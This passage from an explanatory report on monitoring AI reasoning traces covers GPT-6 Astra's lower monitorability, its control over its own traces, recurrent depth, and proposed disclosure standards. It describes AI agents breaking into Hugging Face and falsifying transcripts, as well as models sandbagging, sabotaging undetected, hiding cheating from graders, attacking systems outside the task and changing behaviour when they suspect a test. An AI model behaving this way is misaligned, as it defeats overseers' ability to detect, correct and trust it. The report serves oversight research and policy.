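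An insurer whose assistant runs on a commercial service can't use any of these methods itself because it has no access to the model's activations. Henry suggests running a smaller open-weight model on the same inputs and reading its activations instead. Li and colleagues' results are a reason to expect little from this. The second model's activations would show how that model represents the kitchen claim, and perhaps what any careful reader could find in the text, but not whether the colleague's note had affected the model that set the £3,700.

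## OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, whose reasoning is harder to monitor

Oversight of AI agents will depend heavily on the text they write until monitors that read activations become more reliable. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning traces of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, reveal less than those of earlier models. Two months earlier, an attack by OpenAI's own agents had shown why developers want to read such traces.

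### The attack on Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 had been working on difficult problems from ExploitGym, an academic test in which a model must break into a computer system and retrieve a hidden string of text. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, call the attack arguably the most significant publicly acknowledged case of unsanctioned activity by AI agents. They also report that OpenAI believes its trace monitor would probably have caught the agents if it had been running.

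Nobody can test that view directly, but later experiments make it plausible. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, problems very similar to those in the incident and examined a sample of its traces. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Sol speculated in 43% of the runs about whether other agents were present and whether it could contact them. Astra did so in under 4% of runs. A log of commands would show no sign of such speculation unless the model acted on it. METR's investigation of the incident covered the agents' reasoning as well as their behaviour, although the agents had falsified some of the transcripts.

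OpenAI now monitors both traces and actions whenever Astra uses tools inside the company, and the system alerts staff who can stop the work. OpenAI has added similar monitoring for customers. Because these monitors don't rely on the trace alone, an uninformative trace gives them less evidence but doesn't by itself make them fail.

### A lower score for monitorability

OpenAI tested Astra with a set of evaluations introduced in *Monitoring Monitorability*, which had found most models fairly but not perfectly monitorable. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released most of the datasets and the scoring code, so outsiders can repeat much of the work on models whose traces they can read. In each test, one model does a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what it did. There are three kinds of question:

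- In an intervention test, the researchers change something, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to tell whether the change affected the answer. The colleague's note in the kitchen claim would suit this test.
- In a process test, only a few routes lead to the solution, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- In an outcome test, the researchers can measure some property of the result, such as whether a program cheats, and the monitor has to predict it.

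The score is the true positive rate multiplied by the true negative rate, the same measure Xiong and colleagues used for their small models. A monitor that flags everything scores 0 because its true negative rate is 0. A monitor that flags a random share $q$ of cases scores $q(1-q)$, which is at most 0.25, so only a score above 0.25 is evidence that the monitor learned anything.

OpenAI ran the monitor with access to only the trace, only the actions and final outputs, or all three. With only the trace, scores were lower for Astra than for Sol at most trace lengths, though the gap narrowed as traces got longer. Astra's scores were also generally lower when the monitor had access to all three, but higher when it had only the actions and final outputs.

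Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor mostly because it wrote less. Its traces were shorter and more often empty or nearly empty, and much of the difference disappeared when OpenAI compared traces of equal length. That is less reassuring in practice, because customers choose the model's effort setting, not the length of its trace. At medium effort, Astra's traces were substantially shorter than Sol's, and it scored lower on almost every test.

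Some differences remained even between long traces. In tests built around a patient's opinion on a health question, the opinion shifted Astra's answers while the traces gave reasons that looked independent of it. The kitchen claim showed the same pattern, with a colleague's note in place of the patient's opinion. Astra's final answers, however, acknowledged the opinion more often than Sol's did. In Young's experiments with open-weight models, the traces usually contained more about the hint than the answers did. A monitor that reads only the trace or only the answer can therefore miss the influence.

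Astra's wording also made cheating harder to recognise. On programming tasks with no honest solution, Sol tended to write that it was bypassing a constraint, whereas Astra often described the same workaround as ordinary reorganisation of the code. OpenAI does not take this as evidence of deliberate concealment, but a monitor that looks for admissions of cheating will still miss workarounds described this way.

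Astra's better scores from actions alone only partly reflect real improvement. Its health answers were more candid, but on another test it scored higher because it was worse than Sol at concealing a violation. On two more tests, the difference came mostly from the monitor's mistakes about Sol.

### Control over what the trace contains

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that leading models struggled to follow instructions about how to write their reasoning traces, and called this good news. A model that cannot avoid a forbidden word in its reasoning will probably have trouble hiding a plan there. The test used, CoT-Control, has more than 13,000 tasks. Each combines a question from an established benchmark with an instruction about the trace, such as writing only in lowercase or leaving out certain words relevant to the problem.

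Six months later, Astra followed most of these instructions in traces of moderate length. The UK's AISI, whose findings OpenAI published with its own, saw a similar change in a separate test:

| Measure | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions followed, traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Instructions followed (AISI) | – | 48% | 93% |
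| Length of maths problems solved without a trace (AISI) | – | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

OpenAI compares traces of similar length because long ones are harder to control. In one example, the models were told to identify the official known as the "masked man on the white horse" while thinking about anything except the question. The two older models discussed the instruction and then the question anyway. Astra's trace described sunlight crossing a wooden desk and a mug near a window, and Astra still answered correctly.

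That trace had nothing to do with the answer, so Astra must have worked out or recalled the name outside it. OpenAI's reassurance in March depended on models being unable to disguise their reasoning, so it no longer holds for Astra. However, this doesn't show that Astra disguises its reasoning when nobody asks it to.

Astra's control over its reasoning traces increased during reinforcement learning, which OpenAI had not seen in its previous models and is still trying to explain. OpenAI is fairly confident that no grader put significant direct pressure on the traces. In the March study, larger models had somewhat more control, but more training after the initial stage and more time to think both reduced it. AISI found that Astra's control still diminished considerably over long stretches of reasoning, which helps monitoring.

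When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected. It also sometimes carried out sabotage without being noticed, especially when monitors saw only the trace. However, it could not hide reasoning that it had to write down to do a difficult task.

### Problems solved without a trace

OpenAI concludes from the last of these results that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need no written reasoning. This is less reassuring the more tasks fall into that group, and the group is growing. AISI measured the length of competition mathematics problems that a model could solve half the time in a single pass, with no trace. (Such lengths normally refer to the time a person would need.) The figure rose from 3.6 minutes for Sol to 30.9 for Astra, more than eight times as long. AISI warns that Astra's figure may be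 inflated if some of the problems were in its training data.

OpenAI's experiments with reasoning switched off support the same conclusion. Some tasks required an immediate number, so Astra could not move its working into the answer. OpenAI does not plan to offer customers a version without reasoning, but Astra already leaves some reasoning traces empty when it is free to write them.

An experienced claims handler might take several minutes over the kitchen claim, mostly reading. Assessing it is probably well within what Astra can do without a reasoning trace, so the insurer cannot count on the model needing to write out its reasoning for this kind of work.

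AISI also found that Astra writes its reasoning in a more compressed style than Sol or GPT-5.5 and uses more phrases whose meaning is unclear, although AISI could generally follow the raw reasoning. The insurer never sees raw reasoning, so missing summaries matter more to it. During long simulated cybersecurity tasks, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing from the ordinary customer interface. If that also happens in normal use, a monitor that reads summaries will often have nothing to read.

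AISI did not test whether Astra actually evades monitors, and it had too little time to examine Astra's monitorability on long tasks with tools.

### Better behaviour, measured partly from the traces

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) presents the loss of monitorability alongside a large improvement in alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour fits what its developers and users want. The figures are striking:

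| Behaviour tested | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round an automatic reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Kept looking for a way past a warning | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a decoy system outside the assigned task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused unintended outcomes in workplace tasks | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same, with rules on when to ask the user first | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Drew a serious flag in simulated coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |

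The first two come from tests that OpenAI built after it finished training Astra, so Astra cannot have trained on them. Most of these tests also look at what the model did, so if Astra never attacks a decoy system, an uninformative trace cannot explain the result.

The last row may overstate Astra's improvement over Sol. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, had each model produce the next turn, and ran a monitor over the results. The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. But OpenAI says that it identified misalignment by judging the trace, and Astra's traces are less informative to a monitor. If the monitor caught 80% of Sol's serious misbehaviour and only 40% of Astra's, the true totals would be about 91 for Sol and 85 for Astra, and nearly all of the improvement would disappear.

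Poorer detection could explain the whole 53% reduction only if the monitor caught Astra's misbehaviour less than half as often as Sol's. That seems unlikely for actions such as deleting data without permission, which the monitor can see without reading the model's reasoning. Poorer detection could still explain some of the reduction, but the comparison alone cannot show how much.

A model may also behave better because it suspects it is being tested. In the same simulation, Astra's traces showed this suspicion in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol. OpenAI removed every task on which either model's traces showed it, and Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This check is sensible, but it misses any suspicion that a model didn't write down.

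Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, was more cautious about its own results. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one scenario, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. But at the highest effort setting, half of Astra's traces across Apollo's tests mentioned that it might be under evaluation. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

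Astra did misbehave when AISI simulated difficult cybersecurity tests in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. It attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs, but in only 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. The traces were quite informative here. In a subset of runs chosen because misbehaviour was more likely, every trace showed Astra considering what the task allowed, yet it often went beyond that. Astra also often raised the possibility in these traces that the environment was simulated, and AISI does not yet know how far that influenced its behaviour.

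*Astra is hard to monitor*, a forum post, generally praises OpenAI's statements but argues that the company seems to play down how much monitorability it has lost. This criticism has some merit, because OpenAI stresses that its findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitors. That is true of the evasion results, but the lower monitorability scores come from ordinary tests without that instruction.

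OpenAI describes alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an additional layer. It says it will not accept further degradation in monitorability "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations. It gives no figure for that limit, so it is hard to hold OpenAI to the commitment.

### Recurrent depth

Two days before the release, *The Information* reported that Astra uses a technique called recurrent depth. An ordinary transformer sends a token's activations through each of its layers once and then chooses the next token. A model with recurrent depth, also known as a looped transformer, sends them through some of the layers several times first. If $h_0$ is what enters the repeated layers and $f$ is the computation they perform, then

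$$h_{i+1} = f(h_i), \qquad i = 0, 1, \dots, r-1$$

and the model continues to its final layers only after the last of the $r$ repetitions. Nothing readable comes out in between.

A 60-layer model that runs its middle 40 layers four times would pass each token through 10 + 160 + 10 = 180 layers' worth of computation, with no added parameters. Opaque serial depth, the longest chain of steps a model can run without readable text, grows in proportion to the number of layers run, so it would roughly triple.

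Looping is a smaller change than passing activations from one token to the next, which makes hidden depth grow with the length of the text. A looped model with a fixed number of repetitions still has to write down intermediate results if a task needs a long enough chain of steps, but it can finish more tasks without doing so.

The method is commercially appealing because it can use less computing power for each request, at a time when many businesses complain about the cost of the best models (Fortune, 2026). It also means that part of the reasoning never appears in natural language. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who said that if the report was true it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI has not categorically confirmed the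 report.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that monitorability matters. He co-wrote the 2025 position paper with Korbak and colleagues. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that the same paper asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability, and that Pachocki has now warned against a race towards models nobody can monitor. Three days after Astra's release, Pachocki (2026) called for stronger safeguards and international coordination in *An Alien Mind*.

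OpenAI and the outside researchers disagree about what the architecture did. In the system card, OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes do not account for the rise in controllability. The outside researchers worry mainly about the growth in what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. Both could be right, since a looped design might let Astra solve harder problems without a written trace, while something in its training might have taught it to follow instructions about its trace.

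But OpenAI also found that the two abilities rose together, which makes them harder to separate. One possible reason is that a model that already has the answer can write anything in its trace, as Astra did with the sunlit desk. If so, a design that increases silent reasoning could indirectly affect controllability. To settle the question, outsiders would need details of the architecture and preferably a comparison of models trained with and without the loops.

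### What OpenAI found across training

In November 2026, an OpenAI team that Pachocki helped to supervise published a broader study of how monitorability changes as developers build a model. The team measured monitorability indirectly, through a model's ability to reason without a trace and its control over the trace. It examined four possible influences on these measures. Better prediction in pretraining, the first stage of training, improved reasoning without a trace. Some architectural changes also improved it, which supports at least part of what the outside researchers feared about Astra. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could both increase control over the trace.

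The last finding somewhat supports Redwood Research's suspicion that text from earlier models had affected traces more than accidental grading had. The finding on reinforcement learning and that of Xiong and colleagues, who found that small models often became easier to monitor early in such training, can both be true. Xiong and colleagues measured whether a monitor could detect a hint's influence, and a model can reveal such influences by default while also getting better at concealing them on request.

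OpenAI rightly calls its two measures imperfect. A model may write out its reasoning even when it could solve the problem without doing so, and a model that can control its trace may have no reason to. OpenAI still concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent.

The pretraining result may be the most difficult for developers to act on. Developers track pretraining with log-perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts $N$ tokens of text it has not seen:

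$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Better predictions lower the number, which is what pretraining is for. A developer that avoided lowering it to protect its traces would give up much of what makes a new model better.

Progress in prediction has also sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses OpenAI's figures for 13 models, which OpenAI measured on its own unpublished code. Log-perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, roughly seven times faster. If silent reasoning improves along with prediction, reasoning traces could lose their value much sooner than experience in 2025 suggests.

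In the forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected evidence that how well a model predicts text is strongly correlated with how much it can do without written reasoning. The post asks all leading developers to publish this relationship for their own models, as OpenAI has. A correlation across successive models can't show whether better prediction or some other change between them is responsible. It also covers only the part of the problem that comes from unwritten reasoning. But publishing it would take developers little effort, and it would help outsiders roughly forecast what the next model can do without written reasoning.

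### Reports from Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Other developers have raised similar concerns about their own models. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind describes monitoring its Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging compared to past models", but says that the traces remain legible, informative and free of spontaneous obfuscation. Anthropic's concerns are particularly about its Mythos models.

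Astra may not be the model with the most control over its trace. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, reports that Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on CoT-Control than all current models. Nobody noticed when Gemini 3.1 Pro came out because the test did not exist yet. If Cheng is right, a model with strong control was already in use when OpenAI reported in March that models struggled to control their traces. The apparent jump in control within six months would then partly reflect which models researchers had tested.

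Cheng also quotes Google DeepMind's analysis of a small training run, not part of any production model, in which the reward process could see the model's reasoning. The share of cheating that the model didn't mention in its trace rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% at the end. Features of solutions associated with cheating became 26% more common, while words about cheating became 61% less common. In a comparable run where the reward process couldn't see the reasoning, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the start. The comparison makes it fairly clear that giving the reward process access to the reasoning caused the model to mention its cheating less often, which agrees with OpenAI's earlier experiment with penalised traces.

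These reports are hard to compare because each company chose what to measure. OpenAI gives scores from its own tests, while Google DeepMind describes its models' reasoning traces in words. An insurer choosing between their models could not tell from the reports which model's reasoning a monitor could read best.

### Five proposed disclosures

Davies and Bearman want developers to publish the same few things about every model. They collected 21 possible indicators and scored them for qualities such as how informative they are and how easily outsiders could verify them. They then chose one for each of five conditions that trace monitoring depends on. OpenAI has already published something relevant to each of them for Astra, though not always the full disclosure:

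| Condition | Proposed disclosure | Published for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| The model needs its trace for complex reasoning | Outside access to raw traces, and details of the architecture | Brief access for outside evaluators, with the reported architecture unconfirmed |
| People can read the trace | A legibility score on a standard scale | AISI's description of compressed but mostly understandable text |
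| The trace matches the computation | Scores on varied tests of faithfulness | Tests that add hints or opinions |
| A monitor catches harmful behaviour | The share of such behaviour that evades it | Results for several monitors, including OpenAI's own |
| The trace adds to what actions reveal | The gap between monitors with and without it | Scores for both |

They treat the conditions as a chain, so when several indicators get worse at once, the first condition in the chain that fails shows where monitoring first failed. For Astra, that would be the first condition, since the model needs its trace less than its predecessors did. The last condition has also weakened, because traces alone now reveal less and actions alone reveal more.

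Their audit of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which runs to mid-October 2026, found that no developer reports all five indicators, but each indicator has been reported by at least one developer. They take this as evidence that full reporting is feasible. It shows that each indicator can be reported individually, but a developer may have published only those that were easy to report or flattering for its own models.

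The proposal leaves developers free to choose their tests. Davies and Bearman reasonably want to allow for better methods and make gaming harder. But they also complain that the lack of standard methods makes developers difficult to compare, and letting each developer choose its own tests would not solve that. DeepSeek-R1's admission rates varied so much between studies that a developer free to pick its method after seeing the results could report almost any figure it liked. One remedy would be to require a shared test, such as one of those Guan and colleagues released, alongside whatever newer test the developer prefers.

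Davies and Bearman hope that disclosure will also make developers reluctant to let monitorability decline. They acknowledge that Astra is evidence against relying on that effect, because OpenAI disclosed the decline, drew much criticism and still released the model.

Most of the published figures come from developers' own private tests, and better access for outsiders would help with this. Apollo had three days to test Astra and could see its traces on two of them. It had no access to Sol's traces, so it used GPT-5.5 instead as the comparison for how often Astra's traces showed suspicion of a test. Davies and Bearman recommend repeating their audit either with evaluators who work inside the companies or through an independent verification organisation. Developers may object that raw traces could help competitors train their own models, but sharing traces with a few vetted evaluators carries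 much less of that risk than releasing them generally.

### Stating what each claim depends on

More data would not stop people from drawing the wrong conclusions from it, so Li and colleagues propose a standard for reporting individual claims about oversight. Anyone making a claim would state which property it concerns, what level of access the tester had and what material the tester examined. They would also list every link between the evidence and the conclusion, and mark each one as supported, unsupported or assumed. These labels determine whether the conclusion is licensed, conditionally licensed or not licensed.

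Suppose the insurer claims that its monitor would detect a postcode's influence on a settlement. This is a claim about monitorability, and the insurer has access only to summaries of the assistant's reasoning. The claim holds only if the assistant mentions the postcode in its raw trace, the summary keeps the mention, and the monitor detects it. The insurer can test the monitor by planting postcodes in summaries, but it has to assume the first two steps, so its claim is at best conditional on them.

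The standard would also be useful for OpenAI's claim that Astra produces about half as many serious problems as Sol in coding work. One link in the argument for this claim is that the monitor detects misbehaviour equally well in both models. OpenAI's own scores give a reason to doubt that link, and marking it "assumed" would show readers which experiment to ask for.

Anyone can apply this proposal to existing reports without new access. However, a developer would usually label its own claims and might mark a link as supported on thin evidence, so outside reviewers would have to check the labels.

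Both proposals are voluntary. Constantin reports that under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers file the kind of monitorability reports the 2025 paper requested with the AI Office, which oversees such models. A regulator that received comparable reports from several developers could notice a decline in monitorability that isn't obvious from any single report. The insurer would benefit only if the developers or the AI Office also published the results, and it would still need to know whether the results applied to the summaries it receives.
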